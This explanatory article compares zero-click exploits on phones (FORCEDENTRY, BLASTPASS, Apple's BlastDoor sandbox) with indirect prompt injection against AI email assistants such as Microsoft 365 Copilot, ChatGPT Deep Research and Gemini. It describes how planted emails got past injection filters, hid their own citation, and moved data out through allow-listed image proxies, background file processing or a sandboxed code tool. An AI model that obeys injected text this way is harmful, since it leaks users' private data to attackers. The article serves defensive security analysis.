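# What zero-click attacks on messaging apps teach about AI agents that read incoming mail

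## How content nobody has opened reaches a phone's software and an AI agent

A zero-click attack works without the victim opening, clicking or approving anything the attacker sent. The term comes from phone security. In a well-known case from 2016, attackers texted links to their target, who had to tap one for the attack to work. Beer and Groß, of Google's bug-hunting team Project Zero, call that a one-click exploit. In 2021 they analyzed a newer, zero-click exploit, which the research group Citizen Lab had caught in use against a Saudi activist. It came from NSO Group, one of the companies that sell phone-hacking software to governments, a trade known as mercenary spyware. The exploit arrived over iMessage, Apple's messaging service, and ran without anyone touching the phone.

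Security researchers now also use the term "zero-click" for attacks on AI agents, systems that combine a language model with tools such as search, email or code. For example, a stranger sends an email, the agent reads it in the course of its work, and the text changes what the agent does. The security company Aim Security found such an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss told Fortune (2025) that it was the equivalent, for AI agents, of a zero-click attack on a phone.

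Zero-click attacks on messaging apps and attacks on AI agents that read incoming mail are comparable up to a point. Both rely on inbound content (the email, documents, invitations and messages that outsiders can send to a system), which software handles before any person has judged it. But the software fails in quite different ways.

### Why a phone processes a message before its owner does

A message reaches a phone as raw bytes. Before the phone can show a notification with the first line of text, or a thumbnail of a photo, it has to run a parser, a program that turns the raw bytes of a message or file into a form other programs can use.

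Much of this work happens before the phone shows a notification. An iMessage first passes through several services (Groß, 2020). Silvanovich (2019) surveyed what a remote attacker could reach on an iPhone without the owner's help, and found that the program running the home screen decoded part of each incoming iMessage to prepare the notification. iMessage add-ons could also generate a preview without anyone touching the phone. Strangers could reach the phone in a similar way through text messages, picture messages, voicemail and email.

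The danger is how much code this exposes. A system's attack surface is all the code and functions that an outsider's input can reach, and a messaging app's can be far larger than the app needs. Programs on a device often share parsers, so each parser has to handle any input that any of those programs might pass to it. Silvanovich found that an incoming message on a Mac could reach code for a type of file shortcut that Apple had deprecated in 2012 and that iMessage never legitimately used. Beer and Groß describe a larger example, which arose because Apple wanted animated GIFs to loop endlessly in a chat. The code that set up the looping ran well before the message appeared on screen, and it exposed more than 20 image formats, and probably hundreds of thousands of lines of code, to anyone who knew the target's phone number. Apple has since closed that path, and Groß (2021) examines the wider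 hardening of iMessage in iOS 14.

Code on that scale has bugs, and the ones that matter most here are memory corruption bugs, in which crafted data overwrites a program's memory and sometimes gives the attacker control of the program. For instance, a file might contain more data than its stated length, and a parser that relies on that length will write past the memory it set aside. If the attacker has arranged the overflow well, the parser then runs the attacker's code. Groß's demonstration used a flaw that Apple fixed in 2019 to take over an iPhone within minutes, starting with only a phone number or email address. It gave access to files, passwords and messages, and could have switched on the microphone and camera.

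Phone makers limit the damage by running parsers in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, networks and services a program can reach. An attacker who takes over a sandboxed parser gets only the parser's access, and usually needs a second bug to escape the sandbox.

New features keep adding to the exposed code, and AI features have added a lot. Google's Messages app now transcribes incoming audio, so it has to decode the audio before the user opens anything. On the Pixel 9, a second program decodes the same audio, apparently to make messages searchable. Project Zero (2026) reports that both programs use every audio decoder on the device, including one from Dolby for formats found mostly in films and television. Android phones can't record these formats, and ordinary messages almost never contain them. After about three weeks of preparation, the team found an exploitable bug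 in the Dolby decoder in less than two days. It needed only one more bug, in a hardware driver, to take control of the phone's core.

### What an email assistant does with the same mail

An email assistant also handles mail before its owner has read it, but the stages are different, and the dangerous stage comes later.

These assistants are now ordinary products. In January 2026, Google announced that it was building more of its Gemini model into Gmail, which has more than 3 billion users according to *Google takes first steps toward an AI product* (Munis, 2026). In an everyday example from Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, a user asks Gmail which plumber quoted for the bathroom last year, and the model finds the old email and answers.

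To make that possible, the system first stores and indexes the mail. According to Microsoft's documentation, the index in Microsoft 365 Copilot stores each piece of text as a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. A search for an email in which a colleague praised a designer can then find one that says "amazed" but not "praise". Indexing starts automatically and runs in near real time for the user's own mailbox. Administrators can exclude particular shared sites from the index, but they cannot turn indexing off.

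The next stage is retrieval. When the user asks a question, the system searches the store for items that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt, which is the text the language model receives. Microsoft calls this grounding. In Microsoft's outline, Copilot takes the user's request, adds what it has found in emails and files, sends it all to the model, runs checks on the reply and passes it back to the application. Copilot retrieves only material that the user already has permission to see. That rule stops one employee from reading another's files, but it doesn't exclude a stranger's email, because the user has permission to read anything in their own mailbox, whoever wrote it.

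The model then receives the developer's instructions, the user's question, a colleague's memo and the stranger's email as one continuous stretch of text. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, considers this the root problem, because a model processing the text cannot take account of where each part came from. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains that a language model predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from all the text so far. Nothing in that calculation marks one passage as an instruction and another as material to work on.

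Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in content that a model reads, written so that the model treats it as an instruction. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate's CV contains an instruction to approve the application. The candidate needs no access to the recruiter's system. The term dates from 2022. When the attacker plants the text somewhere for the system to find later, the attack is usually called indirect prompt injection.

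A misled model can do harm only through the software around it. That software includes tools, which are functions the model can call to search files, send a message or run a program. David C advises designers to assume the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. The software may also include an exit route, which is any function through which data can leave the system. An attacker can use an exit route for exfiltration, which means moving private data to someone who should not have it. Willison argues that the same security hole appears whenever a system combines private data, text from an attacker and an exit route.

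Data can leave a system by routes that are easy to overlook. In the attack that Aim Security named EchoLeak, the data left when Copilot's chat window loaded an image. Copilot could not send email on its own at the time, as Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in their case study, *EchoLeak*.

### Two kinds of attack under one name

Some agents start work the moment mail arrives. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building custom agents, lets authors add event triggers, which start an agent when something happens in another system. Microsoft's training module *Make your agent autonomous in Copilot Studio* shows authors how to build a trigger that fires when a new email reaches a monitored Outlook inbox. Other Microsoft training material describes the appeal as "no user message required". According to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, the event produces a payload of data about itself, and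 the agent follows both its author's instructions and any sent through the payload. Microsoft adds that agents act only on their author's design, but prompt injection breaks that assumption. With an email trigger, much as in a zero-click attack on a phone, an outsider decides when the software runs and supplies part of what it reads.

In other assistants, the language model doesn't process the hostile email until the user next asks something. In their account of EchoLeak, Reddy and Gujral assume only that an employee will occasionally make an ordinary request to Copilot, such as asking for a summary of recent mail. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the three Copilot attack chains that Simonovich (2026) disclosed in *ReLeak* in December 2026 also depend on a legitimate request to bring in the email from the inbox.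 Indexing runs in the background, but it only turns text into numbers for searching. The language model, the part that can be misled, receives the email only when retrieval selects it. Press coverage has sometimes blurred this distinction. Fortune, for example, described Copilot as scanning the user's email in the background and then following the instructions it found.

Both kinds of attack meet the definition at the start of this section, because the victim doesn't open, click or approve anything the attacker sent. Silvanovich's older definition for phones is stricter. It also requires the attack to work in real time, which would exclude an attack that waits for the user's next question.

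An attacker who depends on retrieval has to wait until the user asks something to which the email looks relevant. The user is then at the screen, so the software could at least ask before data leaves, whereas an agent that runs when mail arrives may have nobody to ask. But the retrieval attack also runs when the user has just called up private material, so the model processes that material together with the attacker's text.

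### Phone and agent side by side

| | Phone | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers processing | A message arrives, and the phone prepares a notification, preview, transcript or search entry | Mail arrives and starts the agent, or the user asks a question and retrieval brings the mail in |
| What the attacker exploits | A bug in a parser, often memory corruption | The model's readiness to follow text, whoever wrote it |
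| What the attacker gains | Control of the parser and, usually with a further bug, of the whole phone | Use of the data, tools and exit routes that the agent already has |
| Who can fix it | The maker of the faulty component, then the phone maker, then the owner who installs the update | The company running the service can close a particular route; nobody has a complete fix for the readiness itself |

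Phone fixes are slow to spread. Project Zero reported the Dolby bug on June 26, 2025, and Samsung became the first phone maker to patch it 139 days later. Google patched its own Pixel phones 54 days after that, when the bug had been public for 82 days. Other Android owners had to wait for their phone's maker to release the update, and often for their mobile carrier to approve it. Microsoft wasn't especially quick with EchoLeak either. Aim Security reported it in January 2025, and the full fix came in May. But Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

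Once it arrives, a fix for a phone is more complete than a fix for an AI agent. A corrected parser handles the same malicious file safely from then on. Microsoft closed the route that EchoLeak had used, but Simonovich's three chains got data out of the same product the following year (Microsoft has patched those as well). David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate older flaws that confuse instructions with data, because those flaws occur in systems that keep the two separate, and a language model does not.

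Some of the defences used in phone security clearly depend on the flaw being a bug. Apple, for example, compiles the Dolby decoder with an automatic check that stops it from writing outside its allotted memory, and Project Zero has so far been unable to exploit the decoder's bug on an iPhone or a Mac. That check has no obvious counterpart for a persuasive sentence. A sandbox is more transferable to AI agents because it restricts a program in the same way whatever made the program misbehave.

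Participants in the debate favor four different defenses for AI agents, each with a counterpart on phones. The first is to isolate the reader, so that whatever handles a stranger's content cannot access private data or take actions. The second is to remove risky features for everyone, as Project Zero recommends for audio decoders that ordinary messages rarely need. The third, more cautious proposal is a hardened mode, an optional setting for the people most likely to be targets, which switches off functions to reduce the attack surface or the routes by which data can leave. The fourth is to train the model to ignore instructions in the content it reads, which is an agent's closest equivalent to a better-written parser.

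## Attacks shown on assistants that read incoming email

Most of the public evidence about zero-click attacks on AI agents comes from security researchers who attacked a product, told its maker privately and published after the flaw was fixed. The sample is small and overrepresents Microsoft 365 Copilot, partly because one team has attacked it twice. But the researchers describe their attacks in enough detail to show which defenses were in place and how each one failed.

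### EchoLeak, June 2025

An attacker using EchoLeak needed to send just one email, from any address. The email contained only text, so there was no malware for a scanner to detect. Itay Ravia (2025), in the Aim Security write-up that prompted Willison's comments, says Copilot could answer questions using the user's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats. The attack could take anything Copilot had loaded into the current conversation, including earlier chat messages and files it had just retrieved.

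Copilot also had to retrieve the email when the user asked a question. Ravia's team wrote the email so that this happened for questions on various office topics, which made a long wait less likely.

Microsoft had anticipated such attacks, and its first defense was a classifier, a model trained to recognize prompt injection and stop it before it reaches the main language model. The email got past the classifier because it read like an ordinary request to the employee who received it. Ravia considers such emails inherently hard, though not impossible, to detect, and adds that there are few good collections of real attacks to train a classifier on. A more basic difficulty is that office email is full of instructions between people, so a filter that blocked them all would block much of the mail that people want Copilot to read.

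Getting data out was harder. Aim's first idea was to have Copilot's answer include a link whose address contained the stolen data, so that clicking it would send the data to the attacker's server. Microsoft's software removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, but it missed some valid ways of writing them. That gap made Aim's attack work, although the user still had to click the link.

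Images don't need a click, because a browser loads them as soon as it displays the page. The link remover was also supposed to catch outside images, but it had the same gap there. However, the Copilot page let the browser load images only from sites on an allow-list, and the attacker's server wasn't on it.

The list had about 30 entries, nearly all for Microsoft's own services. Ravia's team searched these services for a way to make them fetch an outside address. They first found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found one in Teams without that condition. The browser requested the image from Teams, which forwarded the request, including the stolen data, to the attacker's server.

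Copilot normally names the documents it used for an answer, which might have alerted the user, but the attackers' email caused the model to omit that email from the sources it named. According to Reddy and Gujral, the victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken link or image.

Gruss, quoted in Goldman (2025), *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, is only partly right that Microsoft's attempts to block the attack at several points failed because AI is so unpredictable and the attack surface so big. The classifier and the naming of sources did depend on how a model handled text, and well-chosen text defeated them. But the link remover and the allow-list were deterministic controls, which ordinary software enforces whatever the model outputs. No wording in an email could make the browser load an image from a forbidden site. These controls failed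 because the link remover had an incomplete rule and the allow-list included a service that would forward requests to anyone. Programmers can close gaps like these permanently, as they can with a bug in a phone's parser, but they have to find them first.

Microsoft rated EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) 9.3 out of 10, or critical, on the industry's standard severity scale. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, one level lower. Both scores appear in GCVE's public vulnerability database entry, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Microsoft and the US database agreed that the attack was easy, worked over the internet, required no account and exposed confidential data. They also recorded that it needed no action from the victim, although someone had to ask Copilot a question for it to work.

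Microsoft judged that the damage reached beyond the faulty component and that the attacker could alter data as well as read it. In the database's assessment, neither was true. Microsoft seems to have the better case on reach, because the flaw was in Copilot but the stolen data came from mailboxes and file stores that were otherwise working properly.

Aim called EchoLeak the first zero-click vulnerability in a major AI application. Reddy and Gujral describe it as the first "real-world" exploit of its type, and write that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical, with no confirmed breaches. EchoLeak was real-world in that the researchers attacked a product on sale with its defenses running, but as far as anyone knows it caused no breach either. Willison found it less novel, calling it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia answers that, unlike EchoLeak,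 earlier attacks either required the user to point the chatbot at the malicious material or let the attacker extract only very limited data.

### ReLeak, December 2026

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025. The same research team, now called Cato AI Labs, studied Copilot again the following year and found three more ways to get data out of it. The team published them together as ReLeak on December 3, 2026.

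Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reports that all three attacks began the way EchoLeak did, with an unopened email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary work question. The attacks could reach anything the victim had permission to see. Microsoft had changed its protections since EchoLeak, but its injection filter missed all three. Colantuoni (2026), in *ReLeak: furto di dati tramite Microsoft 365 Copilot*, reports that Copilot did not follow direct commands but could still be misled by instructions that looked like legitimate requests. Aim had exploited much the same weakness about 18 months earlier.

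The attacks sent the data out in different ways. One, CVE-2026-124115, used an image, as EchoLeak had. Copilot put confidential data into the image's address, the browser loaded the image automatically, and Microsoft's search service Bing passed the request on to the attacker's server. EchoLeak had used Teams for that last step. Bing was already on the allow-list that Ravia published in 2025.

Another way to get data out, CVE-2026-124132, used the documents that Copilot can create. The attack made Copilot save a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with confidential data in its address. Microsoft's servers process new files in OneDrive and SharePoint in the background, and they followed the link while doing so. Antipov (2026) reports in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even need to open the email") that in the team's tests the data left between one and eight minutes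 after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file.

The browser's allow-list couldn't block the request, because the browser didn't make it. A user watching the screen couldn't have done much either, because the request was sent later, in a process that no longer involved the user or the chat.

The remaining exit, CVE-2026-78501, was the most direct. Copilot can write small Python programs and run them in a sandbox. Microsoft's documentation guarantees that no network traffic enters or leaves it. The researchers got around the restriction and had the code send confidential data straight to an outside server. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, and its severity score rose from 7.4 to 8.6 on review.

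The sandbox is a deterministic control, and of all the defenses in these cases it most closely resembles what phone makers use. A sandbox that really had no network access would have stopped this attack, so the failure doesn't count against sandboxes in general. But a customer who relied on the documentation would have been misled and would have had no obvious way of finding out. Antipov notes that the same code tool is available to custom agents built with Copilot Studio, though nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

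Gruss told Goldman that his team spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot before EchoLeak. For ReLeak, the researchers instead directed AI agents that produced test scenarios, analyzed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next round of tests, a method attackers can presumably use too.

Faisal concludes that each ability Copilot gained became a new way for data to leave. That describes the file and code routes well, but it fits the image route less well, because Copilot could already display images in 2025 and Microsoft had already closed one route through them. New functions add routes, but an old function can also have several, and a repair may close only the one that researchers reported.

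In either case, the attack entered the same way, through an outsider's email that could direct the model. Microsoft's repairs after EchoLeak blocked particular routes but did not change this. Gruss had predicted as much in 2025, when he told Goldman that a lasting fix would need either extra controls around each agent or a new design that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data. The proposals for isolating the reader attempt that separation.

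Faisal quotes Cato's verdict that "too little progress has been made." Cato sells protection for AI systems and has a commercial interest in saying so. But the flaws are not in doubt, because Microsoft accepted the reports and patched all three.

### SearchLeak and the difference a click makes

In June 2026, between EchoLeak and ReLeak, other researchers disclosed an attack on Copilot's enterprise search that needed the victim's help. According to *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency response team, ThaiCERT, the attacker had to trick someone into clicking a specially made link. The link carried the instructions into Copilot's search, so the attacker didn't have to wait for Copilot to retrieve an email. Underhill (2026), in *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, also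 describes it as one-click theft.

SearchLeak could expose emails, files in SharePoint and OneDrive, and the one-time codes that many services send to confirm a login. An attacker who can read these codes as they arrive may be able to get into accounts outside Microsoft, which makes a mailbox a valuable target.

An attack that requires a click gives defenders extra chances to stop it, because security software can inspect the link and a wary employee may leave it alone. Neither was likely to stop SearchLeak, because its link led to a genuine Microsoft address. ThaiCERT warned that phishing filters might struggle to detect it, and employees who checked where the link led would have found nothing wrong.

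Antipov points out that SearchLeak had used an exit similar to ReLeak's image exit. By late August, Cato had reported a way to reach such an exit from an unopened email. A flaw that needs a click today may therefore become part of a zero-click attack, so companies could be wrong to treat it as minor because of the click.

Link-based attacks on Copilot have also continued. In August 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed CoSnitch, which combined malicious links with lasting changes to what Copilot remembers about a user, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*. Microsoft fixed it on its servers too.

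### Attacks on ChatGPT and Gemini

Other companies' assistants have also been vulnerable to instructions hidden in incoming email. In September 2025 the security company Radware published ShadowLeak, an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that does long research tasks and can connect to a user's Gmail account. The attacker sent the user an email containing hidden instructions. When the user later asked Deep Research to go through their mail, the agent collected personal details from other messages and sent them to the attacker's server by opening a web address there.

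In ShadowLeak, the request that sent the data out came from OpenAI's computers, so the victim's employer could not see or block it. In EchoLeak, the victim's browser started the transfer, so a stricter browser rule could have stopped it, and a company might have seen the traffic on its own network. The route ShadowLeak used is also harder to close without harming the product. Copilot can answer a question about the office calendar without loading an image from an outside site, but a research agent needs to open web pages to do its job.

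Attackers can also reach an assistant through calendar invitations. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrated 14 attack scenarios against assistants built on Google's Gemini, using instructions placed in invitations, emails and shared documents. Asking the assistant about the week's appointments could bring the attacker's text into the conversation. Some scenarios leaked data, while in others the assistant took actions the user had not asked for, such as controlling devices in the user's home or starting a video stream.

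A complete block on outgoing data would have defeated the attacks in the Copilot cases and ShadowLeak, because the attacker needed data to reach a server. It would not stop an attacker from making an assistant switch on a boiler. Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analyzed as high or critical, and estimated that mitigations could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. That is more hopeful than anything in the Copilot record, but it is not based on a count of failed attacks.

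### Repair times and known use

| Attack | How it did harm | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Image request forwarded by Teams | January 2025 | May 2025 |
| Gemini invitations | Data leaks and unwanted actions in other apps and devices | February 2025 | Mitigations in place by August 2025 |
| ShadowLeak | Web request from OpenAI's servers | June 2025 | August 2025 |
| ReLeak, code tool | Direct connection from the sandbox | July 29 to August 20, 2026 | September 17, 2026 |
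| ReLeak, generated files | Link followed by Microsoft's background processing | July 29 to August 20, 2026 | November 11, 2026 |
| ReLeak, images | Image request forwarded by Bing | July 29 to August 20, 2026 | November 15, 2026 |

EchoLeak took the longest to fix of the Copilot flaws. Microsoft attempted a fix in April 2025 but found more problems in May. Gruss put the wait at five months, which he told Goldman was "on the (very) high side". He said it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and teach them about a new kind of flaw.

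That explanation no longer applied in 2026. Cato sent its three reports over about three weeks, so Microsoft took between 28 and 50 days to fix the code flaw and between 83 and 109 days to fix the other two. These fixes came faster than the one for EchoLeak, and faster than the Dolby fix, which owners of Google's Pixel phones waited 193 days for. But for up to three and a half months after Cato's reports, an attacker could still use an unopened email to extract a company's files.

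Microsoft repaired ReLeak on its own servers, as it had EchoLeak, so no customer could miss the update, but customers could do little except wait for it. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in some contexts, though it would then miss some relevant information, and that Microsoft also began stripping certain links and embedded images from incoming content. Outsiders have trouble judging such repairs because they can't examine the corrected software the way they can examine a phone update. When Cato published ReLeak, two of the three flaws didn't yet have a full public record.

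No one is known to have used EchoLeak or ReLeak against a real victim. Microsoft told Goldman that EchoLeak had affected no customers, and its GCVE entry shows that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had recorded no exploitation three days after the disclosure. CISA also judged that attackers could automate EchoLeak, which matters because they can easily email every employee. Cato said that it knew of no customers affected by ReLeak and no real attacks when it published. Google said that nobody had used the Gemini flaws maliciously.

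These statements deserve some weight, especially Microsoft's, because it runs the servers and can search their logs. But an attack that leaves the user with a normal-looking answer will produce few complaints to investigate. The evidence of real attacks is better for phones, where Citizen Lab caught NSO's exploit in use against an actual target. Security firms have found hidden instructions for email assistants in criminals' emails, but the successful thefts described here all took place in researchers' tests. Those tests show that the attacks worked on products people were using, but not how often anyone has tried them.

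## How phones isolated the parsing of messages, and how attackers got round it

Phone makers have worked on this problem longer, against attackers who were already using exploits on real people. In December 2020 Citizen Lab reported that someone had hacked journalists' iPhones through iMessage, apparently with a zero-click exploit from NSO. Citizen Lab did not believe the exploit worked on iOS 14, which Apple had released that September with a redesigned iMessage. Groß spent about a week reverse-engineering the new design and published the results in January 2021.

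The main change was BlastDoor, a separate service that parses almost everything strangers can send over iMessage. Apple moved the most dangerous work into this service and removed nearly everything the service could use to do harm. Apple's security guide calls this "a significant obstacle" for attackers, which is a fair and modest description.

### A message's path through the phone

On iOS 14, an iMessage goes through these steps before its owner sees anything:

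1. One service receives the message from Apple's servers as a push notification.
2. A second service decrypts it with the phone's private key.
3. A third, called imagent, manages the rest of the process. It passes the decrypted bytes to BlastDoor.
4. BlastDoor parses them and returns the result to imagent.
5. If the message has an attachment, a transfer service downloads it from iCloud.
6. If the message needs a preview, BlastDoor parses the preview data too.
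7. A storage service saves the message and triggers the notification, and imagent sends a delivery receipt to the sender.

Before iOS 14, imagent did the basic parsing itself. Even parsing "Hello World" takes several steps, because the phone has to decode the message's container format, check that each field has the right type and decode a second, formatted copy of the text. A link takes more steps because the sender's phone makes a preview of the web page, packs it into an archive and uploads it to iCloud, and the recipient's phone has to download and unpack the archive to show a useful notification.

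Dividing the work among so many services let Apple give each one only the access its job requires. For example, only the service that receives messages and the one that downloads attachments need the network. BlastDoor has the least access of all. Apple's engineers wrote in its sandbox rules that they wanted it "as close to compute-only as possible", meaning it should take in data, calculate and return an answer.

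In the version Groß examined, BlastDoor could not make outbound network connections or use hardware drivers, which have often contained serious bugs. It had almost no access to files, and it could contact only a handful of other services, mostly for logging and notifications. An attacker who took over BlastDoor would find little to steal and no direct way to send it anywhere. Apple had also listed the requests BlastDoor was allowed to make to the kernel, the core of the operating system, but this restriction was unfinished, and the phone logged any other request and let it through.

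Apple wrote BlastDoor in Swift, a language that prevents most memory corruption bugs. This protection was also incomplete, because the Swift code that directs the parsing calls older parsers for some formats, and these are written in C or Objective-C, which lack the same safeguards. The sandbox matters most for these older parsers, including the one that handles the archive format used for link previews, which had been a source of bugs before.

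BlastDoor returns a structured record to imagent, with separate fields for the text, the participants, the time, the message being replied to and so on. Each field has a declared type, so a time has to be a number. As a result, imagent never has to interpret the attacker's original bytes. A hijacked BlastDoor could put false values in the record, but the format gives it few ways to make imagent misread the record.

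A stranger can still write anything in the text field. This is harmless on a phone, which only displays the text, but an AI agent's model would read it.

### Making repeated attempts useless and slow

An attacker who can corrupt a program's memory still needs to know where its code and data are. Phones make this harder by loading code at random addresses. A weakness of Apple's version was that most of the system's libraries sat in one large block, which was at the same address in every program and moved only when the phone restarted.

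Attackers could locate the block by sending messages that made imagent try a guessed address. imagent sent a delivery receipt if the guess was right, but crashed without sending one if it was wrong. About 20 messages were enough. Groß thought this was one of very few general ways to find the block in a zero-click attack on iMessage, and perhaps the only one.

Apple blocked the method in iOS 14. When a program crashes in a way that suggests such a guess, the phone restarts it with a copy of the block at a new random address, so whatever the attacker learned from the crash is out of date.

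The other new defense limits how fast an attacker can try again. Previously, the phone restarted a crashed service after ten seconds. Now the delay doubles with each crash after the first few, up to 20 minutes, so an attacker who relies on guessing eventually gets three tries an hour instead of six a minute. Groß estimated that an attack relying on repeated crashes, which used to take a few minutes, would now take between several hours and half a day.

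Repeated crashes may also alert Apple, because imagent reports to Apple's servers when a message crashes BlastDoor. Groß could not see what Apple does with these reports, but they would be a fairly clear sign of someone guessing repeatedly. In Groß's tests, the servers then began sending delivery receipts for messages the phone had not yet processed, which would mislead an attacker relying on receipts.

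Third-party apps got less protection, because the restart delays covered only BlastDoor and imagent. A third-party app that restarted within two minutes of a crash could get the same memory layout again. Groß warned that attackers could still use the receipt method on a messaging app that restarted quickly and sent receipts automatically.

Groß thought Apple had probably done nearly the best it could while staying compatible with older software. Any of several changes might have stopped NSO's 2020 exploit, but Groß could not tell which one did, or whether NSO merely had to rework it. By September 2021, when Apple issued an emergency fix, NSO had an exploit that worked on iOS 14.

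### FORCEDENTRY went around BlastDoor

That exploit was FORCEDENTRY, which Citizen Lab found in use against a Saudi activist. It didn't have to defeat BlastDoor, because the GIF-looping code ran in a different process with a looser sandbox. iMessage sent that process any file whose name ended in .gif. The image library there identified a file's format from its contents, not its name, so NSO could send a PDF labeled as a GIF. Beer and Groß traced the memory corruption bug to the decoder for a compression format from the late 1990s, once common in office scanners.

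Apple had isolated almost all of iMessage's parsing, but an attacker could exploit the small part it left out. Isolation protects only the code that engineers have moved into the sandbox, and a minor convenience like looping GIFs can easily leave some parsing outside. The looping code was probably meant only to copy the file and change one setting, but it decoded the whole image.

The two defenses against repeated attempts didn't help either, because FORCEDENTRY didn't depend on trial and error. An image decoder normally gives an attacker no way to calculate anything, so working out addresses from inside one is hard. NSO used more than 70,000 of the format's drawing commands to build a simple computer inside the decoder, and used that computer to search the phone's memory. Beer and Groß called the exploit one of the most technically sophisticated they had ever seen.

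NSO still had to escape the looser sandbox, which it did without corrupting any memory. In a second post, Beer and Groß explain that the sandboxed process could send data to the service that manages the phone's mobile connection. One of that service's functions accepted almost any type of object. NSO sent an object containing a query in a small language that Apple provides for filtering lists. Since 2007, these queries had also been able to call other system functions, so they could work as small programs.

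Apple had anticipated part of this danger, so the phone won't run a query from another process until the receiving code approves it. But NSO routed its query through an Apple component that approved every query it received without checking the contents. The query then ran with the mobile service's access, which was enough to contact NSO's server and fetch the next stage of the attack.

Each of these parts worked more or less as its programmers had written it. Beer and Groß found it hard to say where the features ended and the vulnerabilities began. Neither a memory-safe language nor hardware protections against memory corruption would have helped. The escape was more reliable than almost any memory corruption exploit because it did not depend on a particular operating system version. Beer and Groß expected attackers to use more logic flaws of this kind as memory protections improved.

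Apple cut the number of image formats the GIF path would accept, and in iOS 15 it moved GIF decoding into BlastDoor. It also restricted what queries could do. Beer and Groß wanted a deeper change and argued that the code reachable from inside a sandbox should be "minimal, enumerable and reviewable".

Developers had to declare every function that another program could call through Apple's system for passing objects between programs, so those functions could be listed. The system still could not be properly reviewed, because a function that accepted one type of object also accepted every more specialized version of that type. A sandbox is therefore only as strong as the channels Apple leaves open through it, and in 2021 attackers could send a program through one of those channels.

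### BLASTPASS got inside BlastDoor

In September 2023 Apple issued another emergency update after Citizen Lab found a new NSO exploit used against an employee of a civil society organization based in Washington. Citizen Lab named the exploit BLASTPASS, and it worked on what was then the latest version of iOS. It arrived as a pass for Apple's Wallet app, the kind of file that usually holds a ticket or boarding pass. The pass contained malicious images, including one in the WebP format.

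In *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit*, published in March 2025, Beer concluded that the phone had parsed the Wallet pass and its images inside the BlastDoor sandbox, and that the attackers' code had run there too. Beer worked from samples of the exploit and crash logs from failed attempts. People had first thought that BLASTPASS went around the sandbox, as FORCEDENTRY had. Ben Hawkes, a former head of Project Zero, had suggested that the pass caused the phone to process the image somewhere outside BlastDoor.

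Hawkes's idea was partly right. Crash logs from phones that attackers had targeted in November 2023, two months after the patch, strongly suggested that attackers could also reach the same WebP bug through the Messages app, outside BlastDoor.

In the main attack, the sandbox was in the right place, but a parser inside it, the WebP decoder, had a bug. The decoder is written in C, so Swift's safeguards did not apply to it. Surprisingly, BlastDoor also tried to draw a preview of the pass even though it lacked several required files and Apple's ordinary Wallet software rejected it as malformed. The WebP image had a name ending in .png, which makes this the second NSO exploit to reach a parser through a misleading file name.

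The attackers also got past the random memory layout. The pass already contained the correct addresses for that phone when it arrived. Investigators had seen a lot of traffic from HomeKit, Apple's smart-home system, in related cases, so Beer's working theory is that an earlier attack on HomeKit had revealed the addresses. Apple's 2020 change moves the block of libraries only after a suspicious crash. Until then, BlastDoor shares its layout with other programs, so a leak from one of them may be all an attacker needs. Beer suggests giving BlastDoor its own layout.

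Nobody has publicly explained how BLASTPASS escaped the sandbox. NSO encrypted the last known part of the exploit, which very likely contained the escape, and sent the key separately in a later iMessage. The attackers' code handled up to 100 incoming requests in BlastDoor's place, looking for the message with the key. Beer never recovered that message.

This waiting stage shows a limit of isolation. An isolated parser has to see the messages it parses, so an attacker who controls it can read new ones as they arrive, even without escaping. The ban on network access still matters because it stops the parser from sending those messages out directly.

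BlastDoor's sandbox had also become less strict. In 2021 its rules blocked all hardware drivers, but the rules Beer examined allowed a few for graphics. Beer does not say why. BlastDoor had taken over GIF decoding in the meantime, and image processing often uses graphics hardware, so moving more parsing into the sandbox may have required the extra access. If so, making a sandbox cover more code can mean making it less strict.

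BlastDoor still made attacks harder. BLASTPASS needed a way to learn the memory layout, a bug in an image decoder, a way past the checks that Apple's chips make on code addresses, and almost certainly an escape from the sandbox. A failure at any of these points could stop the attack, and some attempts did fail, leaving the crash logs that Beer used. But NSO was evidently able to put together a long chain of exploits, and it seems to have reused some of its techniques from attacks on BlastDoor in 2022.

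Beer concludes that isolating processes "can only take you so far", because it lengthens the chain of exploits an attacker needs without necessarily reducing the amount of code a stranger can reach. The WebP bug supports this, since a decoder moved into a sandbox is still reachable, and ordinary users gain little from being able to receive a Wallet pass containing a WebP image.

### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

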